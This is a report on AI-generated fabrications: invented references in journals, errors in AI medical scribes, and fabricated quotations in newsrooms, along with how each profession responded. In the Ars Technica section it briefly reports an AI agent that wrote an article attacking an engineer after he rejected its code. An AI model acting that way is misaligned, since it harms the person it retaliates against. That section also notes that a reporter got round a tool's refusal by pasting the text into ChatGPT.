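The two findings can both be true, because the preprint study includes only papers that a journal accepted. An editor who sees several fake references will usually reject the whole manuscript, so the paper never enters that study. Once an editor accepts a paper, hardly anyone seems to check its reference list and remove the odd fake. A rejected paper can also still reach the literature if its authors send it to a less careful journal.

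The same pattern appears at arXiv, where volunteer moderators screen submissions without peer review. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv had rejected. By August 2025, invented references were 4.5 times as common in these as in accepted manuscripts. The moderators were evidently rejecting weak papers, which often had fake references too. Even so, 78.8% of the invented references got through moderation. arXiv has since announced penalties for authors who submit them.

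Zhao and colleagues ranked biomedical journals by scientific impact and found markedly fewer invented references in the top tenth and markedly more in the bottom tenth. Among the journals in between, the rate varied from 0.11% to 0.24% without a clear trend. All five publishers in the Nature analysis said that they check references, but each had more than five publications with references that the journalists couldn't confirm.

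So some editors learned, and their checks prevent many errors. The timing suggests they learned from the papers submitted to them. Johnston says she began checking for fake references only in 2025, about two years after *Mata*, and she has since banned authors from resubmitting a paper that contained one. Taylor & Francis, which publishes her journal, told Retraction Watch that it is investing in technology and specialist staff to catch fake references. The publisher PLOS was still "exploring options" for screening in May 2026.

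### After publication

Journals have two main ways to deal with a fake reference in a published article. They can correct the article and publish a notice explaining the change, or they can retract it, which means withdrawing it but usually leaving it online with a warning.

Until recently, publishers usually took no action on papers with fake citations. As of February 2026, they had not acted on 98.4% of the 2,810 papers that the Topaz audit flagged, according to a press release from the University of Eastern Finland, which employs one of the researchers. That leaves about 45 papers with any response. This is partly excusable because many of the papers were recent and publishers can't act on a fake that nobody has reported. But it also means that readers had reported very few. "Most people assume someone is checking", Topaz told ThePrint (*1 in every 277 biomedical papers worldwide has a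 fake citation*, 2026).

Retraction records are a poor measure of the problem. The Retraction Watch Database, the main public list of withdrawn papers, gives reasons for each retraction. But Topaz's team asked such databases to add a category for fabricated references, and without one these cases are hard to count. A count would also leave out articles that journals corrected rather than retracted. Publishers had acted on so few flagged papers that a rise in retractions over the next few years might mean only that they had started working through the backlog.

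The response has been uneven. A Hong Kong paper on fertility that included references invented by AI was retracted in December 2025, about two months after publication, and its senior author gave up a post as associate dean. The Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences took nine months to retract a commentary on the ageing brain. According to 李 and 梅, its authors had the correct PubMed numbers for their sources and asked Microsoft's Copilot to turn them into formatted references. They didn't check the result, and most of the dozen or so references do not exist. Like Hancock in Minnesota, they had not asked a chatbot to find sources, so the best-known warning would have seemed irrelevant to them.

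Other articles remain uncorrected. Retraction Watch's *A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn’t updated article with fake reference* (2026) concerns a pharmaceutical journal that published a criticism of PubPeer, a website where readers comment on published papers. PubPeer's users soon noticed that five of the article's references did not seem to exist. One credited a cofounder of Retraction Watch with a Nature article that the cofounder never wrote. A fake can also go unnoticed for years. In September 2026 an ecologist couldn't find a study cited in a 2024 book chapter, and the publisher, Wiley, is now investigating (Retraction Watch's *Wiley investigating book chapter on biodiversity for fake references* (2026)).

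In November 2026 Taylor & Francis retracted an editorial on academic freedom that the editors of one of its education journals had written. Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracts editorial by education journal's editors for fake references* (2026) reports that the editors couldn't explain how several fake references had got into it. Journal editors are responsible for checking other people's references, but there may be nobody checking the references in what they write themselves.

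Editors and ethicists disagree about how severe the response to hallucinated references should be. In a commentary on the Topaz letter, Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, two former editors of medical journals, argue that journals should retract any paper that contains one, partly because authors would then check their references more carefully. Judges make the same argument for higher fines. Topaz would retract a paper if the fake references are central to its conclusions, as in the urinary surgery article, but thinks a correction is fairer for one or two incidental ones, many of which are probably honest mistakes. In *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct*, David Resnik and Mohammad Hosseini consider how the reference is used. The cited works in a review article are its data, so inventing one can amount to fabricating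 data.

Most affected papers contain only one or two fake references, so Topaz's approach would leave most authors with a correction, which does them little harm and gives others little reason to be careful. Automatic retraction would remove sound research over a stray fake reference. It would also discourage authors from reporting their own mistakes, whereas courts tend to go easier on lawyers who confess.

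Either policy would address only citations to works that don't exist. Hosseini told Retraction Watch that these are the "tip of the iceberg" and that the bigger problem is AI-generated citations that are real but inaccurate, biased or incomplete. None of the audits measured how often a real paper fails to support the claim it is cited for.

Review articles are a particular concern because readers use them in place of the original studies. In the Topaz audit, 16.7 per 10,000 review articles contained a fabricated reference, compared with 10.6 per 10,000 other articles. Topaz told ThePrint that other papers already cite some of the invented references from the urinary surgery article, and that some appear in systematic reviews that inform clinical care.

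## Has the lesson reached patient care?

A fabricated reference in a review article can affect patients through the guidelines doctors follow. Clinicians also use generative AI directly, with no editor to check its output before it affects a patient.

AI scribes, among the most widely adopted tools, listen to consultations and draft notes for patients' files. The clinician should read, correct and sign the draft, and later doctors will treat it as fact. In these notes, the equivalent of a fabricated citation is a symptom, drug or examination that was never part of the consultation. A clerk can't find the error by searching a database, because the source is a conversation that usually only the clinician and the patient heard. The clinician may be checking the note from memory.

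Clinical assistants such as OpenEvidence answer medical questions with references. They can fail the way ChatGPT failed the lawyers, by citing a paper that doesn't exist or a real one that doesn't support the answer. The clinician can catch either error by opening the reference, but usually nobody else sees the exchange.

Hospitals also use generative AI to draft replies to patients' messages. A false sentence in one of these replies is most like a false quotation, because it goes out under the name of a doctor who didn't write it. A patient would probably notice if the reply mentioned the wrong knee, but not if it gave the wrong dose.

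### How often the software is wrong

In *Careless Whisper* (2024), an early study of transcription alone, Koenecke and colleagues ran recordings of people with and without a speech disorder through Whisper, OpenAI's transcription model. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. In current AI scribes, a language model then turns the transcript into a note and can add further fabrications.

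In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Pimenta and colleagues (2025) had 50 doctors check 12,999 sentences of AI-generated clinical notes. The study has ties to Tortus AI, a scribe vendor. The doctors judged 1.47% of the sentences to be hallucinated, and 44% of those serious enough to affect a patient's diagnosis or treatment. The 1.47% rate is per sentence, so the share of notes affected is higher. If a note has 20 sentences and hallucinations fall at random, about a quarter of notes contain at least one (1 − 0.9853²⁰ ≈ 0.26). Hallucinations probably cluster in some notes, which would make the true share smaller.

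The best evidence from real visits comes from a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in July and August 2024. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports that 31 volunteer doctors used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts from their own visits. They found invented information in 11.5% of the rated drafts, an accidental omission in 18%, and an error that could cause serious harm if uncorrected in 19 (5.3%). One draft told a patient to start taking aspirin for ankle pain, though the doctor had not proposed it.

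The vendor could also measure doctors' edits to 960 of the notes, and 14.9% of those had none. If serious errors were as common in unedited notes as in the rest, about 0.8% of all notes, or 60 in the whole pilot, kept a serious error because the doctor changed nothing. Doctors presumably leave good drafts alone more often than bad ones, which would lower the figure. But doctors can also miss a serious error in a note they do edit, and this estimate doesn't count those cases.

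Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, gave three commercial AI scribes the same 142 consultations, some recorded and some scripted, none with real patients. A language model listed 13,678 possible errors in the 565 notes and rated 5,898 of them as important. Two models then tried to refute those, and 618 survived. By this strict standard, 31.3% of the notes had at least one important error. A doctor on the team upheld 20 of 21 sampled errors, and an outside clinician upheld 12 of 12.

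Two of the three products included physical examinations in their notes on telephone consultations. In one call, the clinician says that an examination would normally come next but isn't possible. The note still describes the rash as if someone had examined it.

When Fox and colleagues also repeated part of the review with a more lenient instruction, the share of proposed errors that the reviewing model accepted rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained an error, depending on the standard, so two hospitals could use the same product and report very different error rates. Comparing studies that use different standards therefore can't show whether scribes are improving.

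Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's study that found hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and 20% of doctors' notes on the same visits. They also cite a comparison in which blinded raters scored 11 AI scribes below human note-takers on every measure. But in *Ambient AI in Primary Care*, an August 2025 survey, 55% of British GPs who use scribes rated the output better than standard notes.

There is much less evidence on assistants that give references. ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation, tested chatbots for its 2026 list of health technology hazards. But it deliberately excluded products built for health, such as OpenEvidence, according to the Betsy Lehman Center's *AI chatbots top ECRI's list of health technology hazards for 2026*. ECRI's tests therefore did not measure error rates for products designed for clinicians.

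*Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (Yesil Science, 2026), a blog summary of a preprint by Bodanki and colleagues, reports that generative AI built into a hospital's record system regularly invented clinical details, although doctors found it easy to use.

### Does a signature mean that someone checked?

Defenders of all these tools say that a clinician reviews the output. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (Office of the Auditor General of Ontario, May 2026) examined how the province approved 20 scribe vendors. Each vendor ran the same two simulated consultations through its product, and medical evaluators compared the notes with the recordings. Nine products invented content, such as a statement that the doctor had found no masses. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one prescribed, and 17 missed important details about mental health in at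 least one test. Accuracy counted for 20 of the 530 points in the evaluation, with no minimum score, so a vendor could score zero on it and still win approval.

According to a news article in JMIR, a digital health journal, doctors replied that the tests dated from 2024 and ignored their review of the notes. Will Falk, a consultant who has written about AI in Canadian healthcare, told Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) that the industry had known about hallucinations for several years and that "every serious deployment assumes clinician review". Ontario assumed it too and issued guidelines on reviewing notes, but the software didn't make doctors confirm that they had done so.

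Review also works better for false statements than for omissions. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) points out that a clinician can see a false sentence and delete it, but has to remember the conversation to notice that something is missing. Most audits find more omissions than inventions. In one case, an AI scribe in England left out a consultant's instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine medication.

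Patients sometimes catch AI scribe errors that the signing clinician missed. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a patient in England who read in their record that they had demyelination, a kind of nerve damage found in multiple sclerosis. The test result was "null demyelination", but the scribe had left out "null". Another note recorded advice to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed. *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* (Gefen, 2026) describes a patient who found a false record of drug use in a medical letter.

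Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) reports a poll in which nearly 90% of people with a recent appointment were unaware of any AI scribe. Many of those appointments probably didn't involve one, but patients who don't know that a scribe was used have less reason to read the note closely.

### Few errors or few reports?

Medicine has more channels for reporting mistakes than law or journalism, yet few AI errors have come through them. The MHRA, which regulates drugs and medical devices in Britain, runs the Yellow Card scheme for reporting safety problems. The health service magazine HSJ (2026) found that the scheme had received five reports about AI scribes in the 12 months to early May 2026. Some were about files that would not save or about patients' consent. The reporting website recognised only 3 of the 23 suppliers registered with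 NHS England, and the MHRA added the others after HSJ asked.

Five reports look like very few beside the GP survey, which fell within the same 12 months and included only 141 scribe users. Of these, 45 said they saw errors often or always, and 20 of them described errors with significant or critical implications. Many of those GPs must have corrected the note before signing and may reasonably have thought there was nothing to report. But a report of a wrong drug that one doctor caught is still useful to a safety scheme, because the next doctor may miss it.

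Complaints to professional regulators are also rare. The General Medical Council (GMC), which licenses British doctors, received eight about doctors' use of AI in 2025 and six in the first half of 2026, HSJ reports. Only two of the 2025 complaints led to an investigation. The regulator for nurses and midwives received five over the same 18 months. In the United States, Healthcare Dive found no public malpractice cases tied to AI scribes, though a doctor and lawyer it interviewed cautioned that "that doesn't mean there are zero". Patients can bring a malpractice claim only if they were harmed and know why, and a private settlement may leave no public record.

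ECRI relies less on people coming forward because it combines incident reports with its own investigations and tests. It ranked chatbot misuse first among its health technology hazards for 2026. In one test, a chatbot approved an electrode placement that would have put the patient at risk of burns, according to Fierce Healthcare's *ECRI flags misuse of AI chatbots as a top health tech hazard*. The ranking reflects ECRI's judgement about what hospitals should deal with first and doesn't measure how often patients are harmed.

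The Ontario findings show that errors can be recorded without reaching anyone who could learn from them. During procurement, evaluators noted that AI scribes had written down the wrong drugs and invented findings, but the public heard about this only when auditors read the evaluators' comments. The OECD's monitor then listed the affair, which involved no hospital incident report, as *Ontario Medical AI Scribes Found to Produce Dangerous Errors and Hallucinations* (2026).

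The low number of public cases is therefore much stronger evidence that few errors are disclosed than that few occur. The evaluations can't show how many patients have been harmed, because they examined drafts and not what happened after doctors signed them. England's patient-safety investigator, HSSIB, has opened an inquiry into AI scribes in hospitals. HSSIB's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals* warns that the routes for reporting AI incidents may not be mature enough to reveal new risks. HSSIB expects to publish its findings in summer 2027.

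### What medical bodies give as their reasons

Official guidance is the most direct test of whether medicine learned from other professions, because its writers could cite the lawyers' cases as a reason for acting.

Medicine does well on timing. The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), which represents the bodies that license American doctors, adopted guidance on AI in April 2024 (FSMB, 2024). That was three months before the American Bar Association issued its first formal opinion on generative AI, although the scandal had been in law. The FSMB guidance covers all kinds of AI and holds doctors responsible even when an employer supplies the tool, as Law360 notes.

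More recent documents explain their origins, and none of the explanations involves a failure in law, publishing or journalism. FSMB's *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup* (2026) cites the rapid spread of AI in patient care and state schemes for trying out new rules. HSSIB acted on concerns from national bodies and others in healthcare, and Healthwatch acted on patients' complaints. According to HSJ, the GMC published advice on AI in response to complaints it had received. The Ontario auditor cited England's April 2025 guidance on scribes as a better model.

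The English guidance had told hospitals to use only scribes registered as medical devices, but that soon changed. MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), published on 29 July, says a scribe is not a medical device if it only transcribes, summarises or drafts letters for a clinician to review. It calls hallucination "a well-known behaviour of GenAI" but gives no example from another field. On the same day, NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a joint letter with the MHRA, told hospitals that users must validate the output before relying on it. The letter mentions automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily, but no other profession.

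For the simplest scribes, English policy depends heavily on the clinician's review. The court cases are a warning about this safeguard, since lawyers also had a duty to check their filings and signed some without doing so. The MHRA gives manufacturers sounder general advice, which is to reduce risks through design first and treat warnings as the weakest protection. But this guidance doesn't cover products that fall outside the device rules.

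The Ontario auditor recommended that scribes make users confirm that they have reviewed each note, much as Judge Starr made lawyers certify that a human had checked any AI text. The auditor's idea may not have come from the courts, since the auditor doesn't mention them and doctors signed their notes long before chatbots existed. The explicit comparison comes from an English law firm, Kingsley Napley (2026), which discusses clinical AI in the same article as a trainee barrister whose false citations met the threshold for contempt of court.

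The legal cases may have influenced medical bodies that don't cite them. Hallucination became "well-known" partly through newspaper stories about lawyers, and a regulator who had read those stories might see no need to mention them. Minutes or interviews could show this, but without them the simpler account is that medical bodies learned from the software itself, their own tests and their own patients.

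Medicine's tradition of reporting and studying errors, part of it borrowed from aviation, may still have helped. UC Davis measured the severity of its scribe's errors before deploying it widely, without a public scandal forcing it to. Few law firms are known to have tested a chatbot this way before using it. HSSIB began investigating before any widely known death. The opposing view is that the medical profession gave accuracy hardly any weight when it approved scribes, and that confidentiality hides whether doctors now check more carefully.

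Hospitals could do much to settle the dispute. With patients' consent, they could keep the recordings from a random sample of consultations and have someone who wasn't there compare them with the signed notes. Repeating this each year with the same standard would show whether fewer errors were left in the signed notes. Checking the software's drafts as well would show whether any improvement came from the doctors or the software.

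## Did newsrooms that reported on the problem avoid it?

Journalists were more likely than doctors to know that lawyers had cited invented cases, because journalists reported it. The New York Times made *Mata v. Avianca* famous in May 2023, and Ars Technica, a technology site, published Belanger's 2025 article on invented citations in American court rulings. In 2026 both outlets published quotations that AI tools had made up and their editors had not caught, so lack of information can't explain the errors.

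### Press Gazette's tracker

Tobitt (2026), in *AI in journalism*, keeps a running list of cases where AI has gone wrong in the news business. It appears in Press Gazette, a British trade publication, and its stated aim is "to help publishers to learn from these mistakes". In April 2026 Tobitt's page had 12 entries. By 13 October it had 33, and they cover very different failures:

| What mainly went wrong | Entries | Example |
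|---|---|---|
| A journalist's AI tool invented quotations | 4 | Ars Technica |
| A journalist's AI tool got other facts wrong | 4 | Chicago Sun-Times book list |
| False writers | 12 | Wired, Science |
| False experts quoted as sources | 2 | An "art therapist" in Forbes and Vice |
| Authors drafted or edited with AI against house rules or without saying so | 5 | Financial Times opinion column |
| Chatbot text left in a published piece | 3 | The Telegraph |
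| AI-altered pictures or a wrong byline | 3 | A faked photograph of Thai police |

The eight entries in the first two rows resemble the lawyers' error because, in each, someone with a duty of accuracy took a tool's output as fact without checking it. The book list is the closest match, since a nonexistent novel attributed to a real novelist is much like a nonexistent case attributed to a real judge. CNET's arithmetic errors in 2023 are the loosest match.

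The other entries have less in common with *Mata*. The Financial Times attached a notice to a Harvard professor's column because he had used AI to condense it. The Wall Street Journal defended a column that a hedge fund billionaire had written with AI, saying the opinion was his own. Tobitt reports no invented facts in either. Leftover chatbot text, such as a Telegraph paragraph offering two more subheadings, suggests that nobody read the final copy closely, though the facts around it may be right. An editor who buys an article from a fake writer is more like the judge who receives a false brief than the lawyer who files it.

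The list's growth is weak evidence of whether newsrooms are getting better or worse. Six of the 21 entries added since April describe older events, including the Ars Technica case. The list has no entries between November 2023 and January 2025, so it omits the Wyoming reporter who resigned in August 2024 over AI-written quotations. One entry covers almost 100 articles that users of Iranian ChatGPT accounts placed in about a dozen outlets, while two entries cover one fake freelancer, "Margaux Blanchard", and the investigation that followed.

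Errors that a newsroom quietly fixes are also likely to be missing. Columbia Journalism Review, a magazine about the press, describes a mistaken line in an article that the newspaper group McClatchy produced with an AI tool. Someone removed the line without publishing a correction, apparently against company policy. A McClatchy executive said the line had merely been unclear.

### Where the checks failed

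In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times and the Philadelphia Inquirer carried a summer reading list that credited nonexistent books to real authors such as Isabel Allende and Andy Weir, according to the OECD's *Major Newspapers Publish AI-Generated Fake Book List* (2025). A freelancer had used AI to write it for King Features, which sells ready-made content to newspapers, and didn't look up the titles. King Features passed the list on, and the Sun-Times inserted the supplement containing it "without review from our editorial team" (quoted in Tobitt).

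King Features had a strict policy against AI-created content, and the Inquirer's editor said the list violated the paper's policies too. But a ban on AI doesn't ensure that anyone checks whether the listed books exist. Afterwards King Features dropped the freelancer, and the Inquirer said it was looking for better ways to vet supplements. The Sun-Times began to require that licensed content meet its editorial standards and carry a clear label. This addresses the failure to review licensed content, provided somebody reads each supplement.

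Ars Technica's failure came from its own staff. On 13 February 2026 it published a story about Scott Shambaugh, an engineer who had rejected an AI agent's code, after which the agent generated an article attacking him. The story contained quotations that Shambaugh had never written or said. According to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* (2026), the site's senior AI reporter, Benj Edwards, was working in bed with a fever when he tried to use an experimental AI tool to pull exact quotations from Shambaugh's blog. The tool refused because the post described harassment, so Edwards pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why. He ended up with a paraphrase, which he mistook for Shambaugh's words and did not check against the blog.

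Shambaugh guessed instead that a chatbot had failed to open his blog, which he said blocks AI agents, and had made up plausible quotations, OSnews reports. Under either explanation, opening the blog post would have exposed the error. The site that published the story retracted it two days later and subsequently fired Edwards.

Peter Vandermeersch edited leading newspapers in Belgium and the Netherlands for two decades, then ran the Irish arm of the publisher Mediahuis. By 2026 he was Mediahuis's fellow for journalism and society and wrote a blog about the future of the press. That March, NRC, a Dutch newspaper he had once edited, reported that 15 of his 53 blog posts contained quotations that did not appear in the works he cited. Seven of the people quoted confirmed that they had not said those things in the cited works.

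Vandermeersch had told his readers that newsrooms must invest in verification. The Irish Times' *Once one of the most influential people in Irish media* points out that he had also written about British newspapers quoting people who did not exist. Vandermeersch explained that he had worked from AI summaries of reports and should have presented the quoted words as paraphrases. One of the people he misquoted rejects this explanation in Columbia Journalism Review's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026). He had attributed quotations to eight people from an issue of that magazine in which none of them appeared, so there was nothing to paraphrase.

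He had also noticed late in 2025 that two of his posts contained AI-generated quotations, but he didn't correct them, Tobitt reports. By then he knew the danger from his own mistakes as well as other people's. Mediahuis suspended him.

The fourth case involved a politician's speech. On 14 April 2026, the New York Times quoted Pierre Poilievre, the leader of Canada's Conservatives, calling politicians who had switched parties turncoats. Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre* identifies the writer as the paper's Canada bureau chief. The Times corrected the article 17 days later. Its editors' note, which Willison (2026) reproduces, says the remark was an AI summary of Poilievre's views that the tool "rendered as a quotation", and that the reporter should have checked the output. Weeks earlier, the Times had dropped a freelance reviewer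 whose AI tool had copied material from a Guardian review.

In the last three cases, a journalist used a tool to handle a real person's words, and the tool's wording ended up inside quotation marks. A journalist at the Danish newspaper Berlingske made a similar mistake in May 2026. The journalist meant to have a tool summarise expert quotations from an earlier article but never supplied the article, and the tool invented quotations. As with Hancock's declaration in Minnesota, the lesson of *Mata* may not have seemed to apply.

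Ordinary editing doesn't necessarily catch such errors, because an editor can improve a book's prose without checking its sources. Rosenbaum (2026), in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, reports that his book still contained 26 quotations that didn't hold up after five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes.

### What the rules did

In at least five of the eight entries that resemble the legal error, the publisher or its supplier said that the work had broken an existing AI rule. Publishers have a reason to say this, because it puts the blame on one person. The rules may still have helped, since Tobitt's list can't include the articles that a rule kept free of errors. Nobody has sampled published quotations the way Zhao and colleagues sampled scientific references. Quotations from public speeches would be a good place to start, because anyone can compare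 them with a recording or transcript.

Ars Technica made the most specific change. Its *Editor's Note* (2026), published with the retraction, mentioned a written policy that AI-generated material must be labelled and used only for demonstration. The policy that Ars Technica published for readers in April goes further and forbids reporters to use AI to "generate, extract, or summarize" anything that they then attribute to a named source, even as a paraphrase. Reporters must also tell their editors when they use AI in reporting, and may not describe material as reviewed unless they have examined it themselves.

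It is unclear how new the ban on extraction is. Tobitt describes the guidelines as updated, but according to the policy, its standards have applied since AI tools became available. If the ban already existed, the site's own reporter covering AI either didn't know about it or ignored it. Either way, the ban addresses what went wrong more directly than a general instruction to verify. Edwards wanted exact quotations and believed he had them. Under the ban, he would have had to copy them from the blog himself, so there would have been no AI version to mistake for the original. But an editor can't easily tell when a reporter has broken the ban.

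The Times responded less directly. After the Poilievre correction, it reminded all its freelancers that they must not submit anything AI has generated or modified. Pugliese, in *NYT just sent a memo to all freelancers on use of A.I*, treats this as a response to the error, although the memo is worded as a periodic reminder and doesn't mention Poilievre. A staff member had made the mistake, so if the memo was a response, it went to the wrong people. The Times may have done more in private.

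### False freelancers

The largest group of entries concerns writers who lied about who they were, which a rule about AI does little to prevent. Wired banned AI-generated text from its stories in March 2023, even for a few sentences of boilerplate (Nieman Lab, 2023), but in May 2025 it published an article by the false freelancer "Margaux Blanchard."

Wired's editors became suspicious when Blanchard made an odd request about payment. They ran the story through two AI detectors, which both classified it as probably written by a human. After looking more closely at the details, the editors concluded that it was an AI fabrication. Talking Biz News quotes Wired's admission that the story had not received a proper fact-check or a senior editor's review, both of which first-time contributors should generally get. Wired's lesson was to follow its existing procedure.

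Business Insider had published two personal essays under the same name, which it removed after Press Gazette investigated Blanchard. It then checked its other first-person essays and took down 38 in all. Its editor-in-chief told staff in a memo that it had "bolstered our verification protocols", but the part that Tobitt quotes gives no details that other editors could copy.

Ten months after the Blanchard affair became public, an impostor deceived the news section of Science. On 19 June 2026, the section published an article on how the heartbeat affects the brain under the name of Caroline Williams, a real British science journalist who was not involved. The editors and sources had dealt with the impostor only by email, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Fake Caroline* (2026). Science found no specific errors in the article, but two of its quotations had already appeared in other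 writers' stories. Science removed the article on 16 September. John Travis, its managing news editor, said editors will now need to talk to writers by phone and video, but conceded that this is probably not a perfect system either.

Wired's remedy would have only partly protected Science. A fact-checker might have caught the two recycled quotations, but the other scientists could have truthfully confirmed that they had answered questions from someone calling herself Caroline Williams. Looking up the writer's past work would also have falsely reassured editors, because the real Williams has published plenty.

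Science's remedy, a phone call, helps most if the editor asks hard questions. Undark, another science magazine, insisted on speaking to an unknown writer and found that she didn't know the material in her pitch. But "Victoria Goldiee", a suspected fabricator who offered a story to the Toronto magazine The Local, cheerfully answered question after question on a call with its editor. She hung up only after he told her that a professor she had quoted denied speaking to her. A call also doesn't prove that the writer is who they claim to be. One impostor wrote to an American finance site from an address very similar to a real journalist's, so it is safer to contact writers through details that the editor has found independently.

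After publishing three opinion pieces by a writer who seems not to exist, the Ottawa Citizen began requiring new opinion writers to live in Ottawa or visit often, meet a staff journalist in person and pose for a photograph. These rules would stop most impostors, but they also shut out honest writers who live elsewhere and rarely visit. Brendan Maher, an editor at Nature, told Columbia Journalism Review that he now has to mistrust anyone new who approaches him, and that this hurts junior people in the field.

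### Did one newsroom's failure change another?

Newsrooms that reported on AI failures didn't reliably avoid them. Ars Technica covered the Chicago book list in May 2025, nine months before it published its own invented quotations. The Guardian also covered the list, and that autumn ran a personal essay by Goldiee, which it later removed. The Daily Beast reported on Business Insider's deleted essays. In 2026 it tried AI-written 150-word news summaries, and an error got through despite its safeguards (Arana, 2026, *The Daily Beast's AI Could Crack Jokes. It Couldn't Check Facts*). These outlets publish a great deal, so one known error each doesn't show that their staff learned nothing.

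Editors do warn one another about particular impostors. Jacob Furedi, editor of the small publication Dispatch, alerted Press Gazette to Blanchard, which led several outlets to remove articles. *A scammer impersonated a science journalist. It worked* (Cutts, 2026) recounts how Nature's editors exchanged several rounds of emails with the false Williams before they realised something was wrong, even though one of them knew the real Williams. Maher told the real Williams, who posted warnings on LinkedIn that an editor at Science saw. Such warnings don't stop an impostor who uses a new name.

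One newsroom's failure can also make another's more likely. The Ottawa Citizen and the Canadian magazine Policy Options both accepted articles from the same apparently nonexistent writer. Policy Options did so partly because other Canadian publications had already carried his byline, which its editor called "a form of trust cascade in which publication itself becomes a credential".

There is less evidence that a failure elsewhere led an outlet to change its procedures. None of the publishers that Tobitt quotes gives another newsroom's failure as the reason for a new rule. After the Ars Technica retraction, OSnews explained why it doesn't use AI, but it was describing an existing practice. The best candidate is The Local, which announced an AI policy a week after publishing its investigation of Goldiee. The investigation had uncovered failures at several other publications, but Goldiee had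 also nearly deceived The Local itself.

Undark has required freelancers since about October 2025 to confirm that they have read its ban on AI-written pitches and drafts. Its editor writes that this "hasn't mattered". The magazine also turned down the false Williams, but only by luck, because the idea didn't suit it. A list of incidents would wrongly make it look as if Undark had learned to spot impostors.

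Part of the difficulty is that journalism has no body that can impose a rule on every newsroom, as a court can on everyone who files with it. News organisations are left to write their own AI rules, as Columbia Journalism Review's *How to Develop AI Guidelines* (2026) notes.

### A legal magazine without the lawyers' lesson

If lessons travel through contact between professions, a magazine for lawyers should have had an advantage in avoiding the problem. In September 2025, more than two years after *Mata*, the Journal of the Law Society of Scotland published an article by Goldiee about law firms disappearing from the Highlands. The Local's editor couldn't find the ordinary Scots it quoted, one of the lawyers appeared to be fictitious, and a law professor said she had never spoken to Goldiee.

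The journal removed the article on 31 October. In *An important correction and apology to Journal readers*, its editor, King (2025), said the quotations were probably fabricated. Nobody has proved that a chatbot wrote them, although The Local's editor thinks the article reads like AI text. King told The Local's editor that the quotations had not seemed suspicious because they were what he would have expected those people to say. The professor agreed that hers was "the sort of thing I might say".

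Similarly, many of the lawyers' invented cases got through because they sounded like the law the lawyers hoped to find. The resemblance is easy to miss because a legal database can expose an invented case but not an invented interview. The equivalent check for an interview is to ask the people quoted, which The Local's editor did by email. King apologised to them and said that the journal was urgently reviewing its editorial processes. This is only one article, and King may have been careful about legal citations all along, but working for a legal audience did not lead the magazine to check its interviews.

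## Does a warning change what people check?

Benj Edwards reported on AI for a living, Peter Vandermeersch had written about false quotations, and the Alabama lawyer had just promised a court to stop. All three still passed on material that a chatbot had invented. Their cases show that people can know the danger and still not check, but not how much difference knowing makes, because nobody knows what the same people would have done without a warning, or how many of their colleagues heard about the danger and did check. Researchers can measure that difference in an experiment by warning a random half of a group, giving everyone the same task with the same faulty software, and seeing who catches the errors.

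By 2025 most people had already heard some kind of warning. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 American adults in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. They found that 70% thought generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and a majority thought it at least sometimes makes up things that don't exist. About three-quarters of those who answered a question about checking said they check its output at least some of the time, but that group could include people who check only one answer in twenty.

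Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, review the experiments and distinguish three things that researchers tend to conflate. Scepticism is recognising that an answer may be wrong, verification is checking it against another source, and reliance is letting it affect a decision. A user can be sceptical and still rely on the answer. All 18 studies in their table examine reliance, but only six examine verification, so most of this evidence shows whether people accepted a wrong answer but not whether they checked it.

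### Warnings about a particular task

Researchers at Boston University warned students that ChatGPT tends to summarise academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex mathematics, then had them do related tasks with the chatbot. Psychologists call such a warning an inoculation, the metaphor Willison used when he guessed that *Mata* would protect other professionals. According to Scientific American, students warned about the summaries were significantly more likely to check ChatGPT's work on that task. The warning had no significant effect on the mathematics problems, and few students checked those answers.

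The magazine does not give the number of students or the size of either effect, so the warning about mathematics may have had a small effect that the study couldn't detect. The study reportedly compared students who were warned about the task in front of them with students who were not. It showed that a warning can fail even on the task it names, and a warning about somebody else's task is presumably less likely to work. But the study didn't test whether a warning about summaries makes anyone more careful with mathematics, which would be closer to a doctor learning from a lawyer.

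Other studies also support specific warnings. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who read descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail caught more of its errors in three kinds of task. In a 2021 experiment by Chiang and Yin, a short text explaining that an AI system performs worse on unfamiliar data made people less likely to follow its mistakes.

### General warnings

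The warning most users see is the line under the chat window. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested it on 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student diagnosed three ambiguous cases, read an argument for the other diagnosis that the researchers attributed to ChatGPT, and could then change their answer. The half who saw the warning prominently displayed changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time, compared with 15.3% for the others.

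This is weaker evidence against warnings than the title suggests. The students gave ChatGPT's opinion about half the weight that people in earlier advice experiments gave their advisers, so the warning had little deference to reduce, as Kıyak and colleagues point out. The cases were also ambiguous by design, so a student who switched had not necessarily made a mistake.

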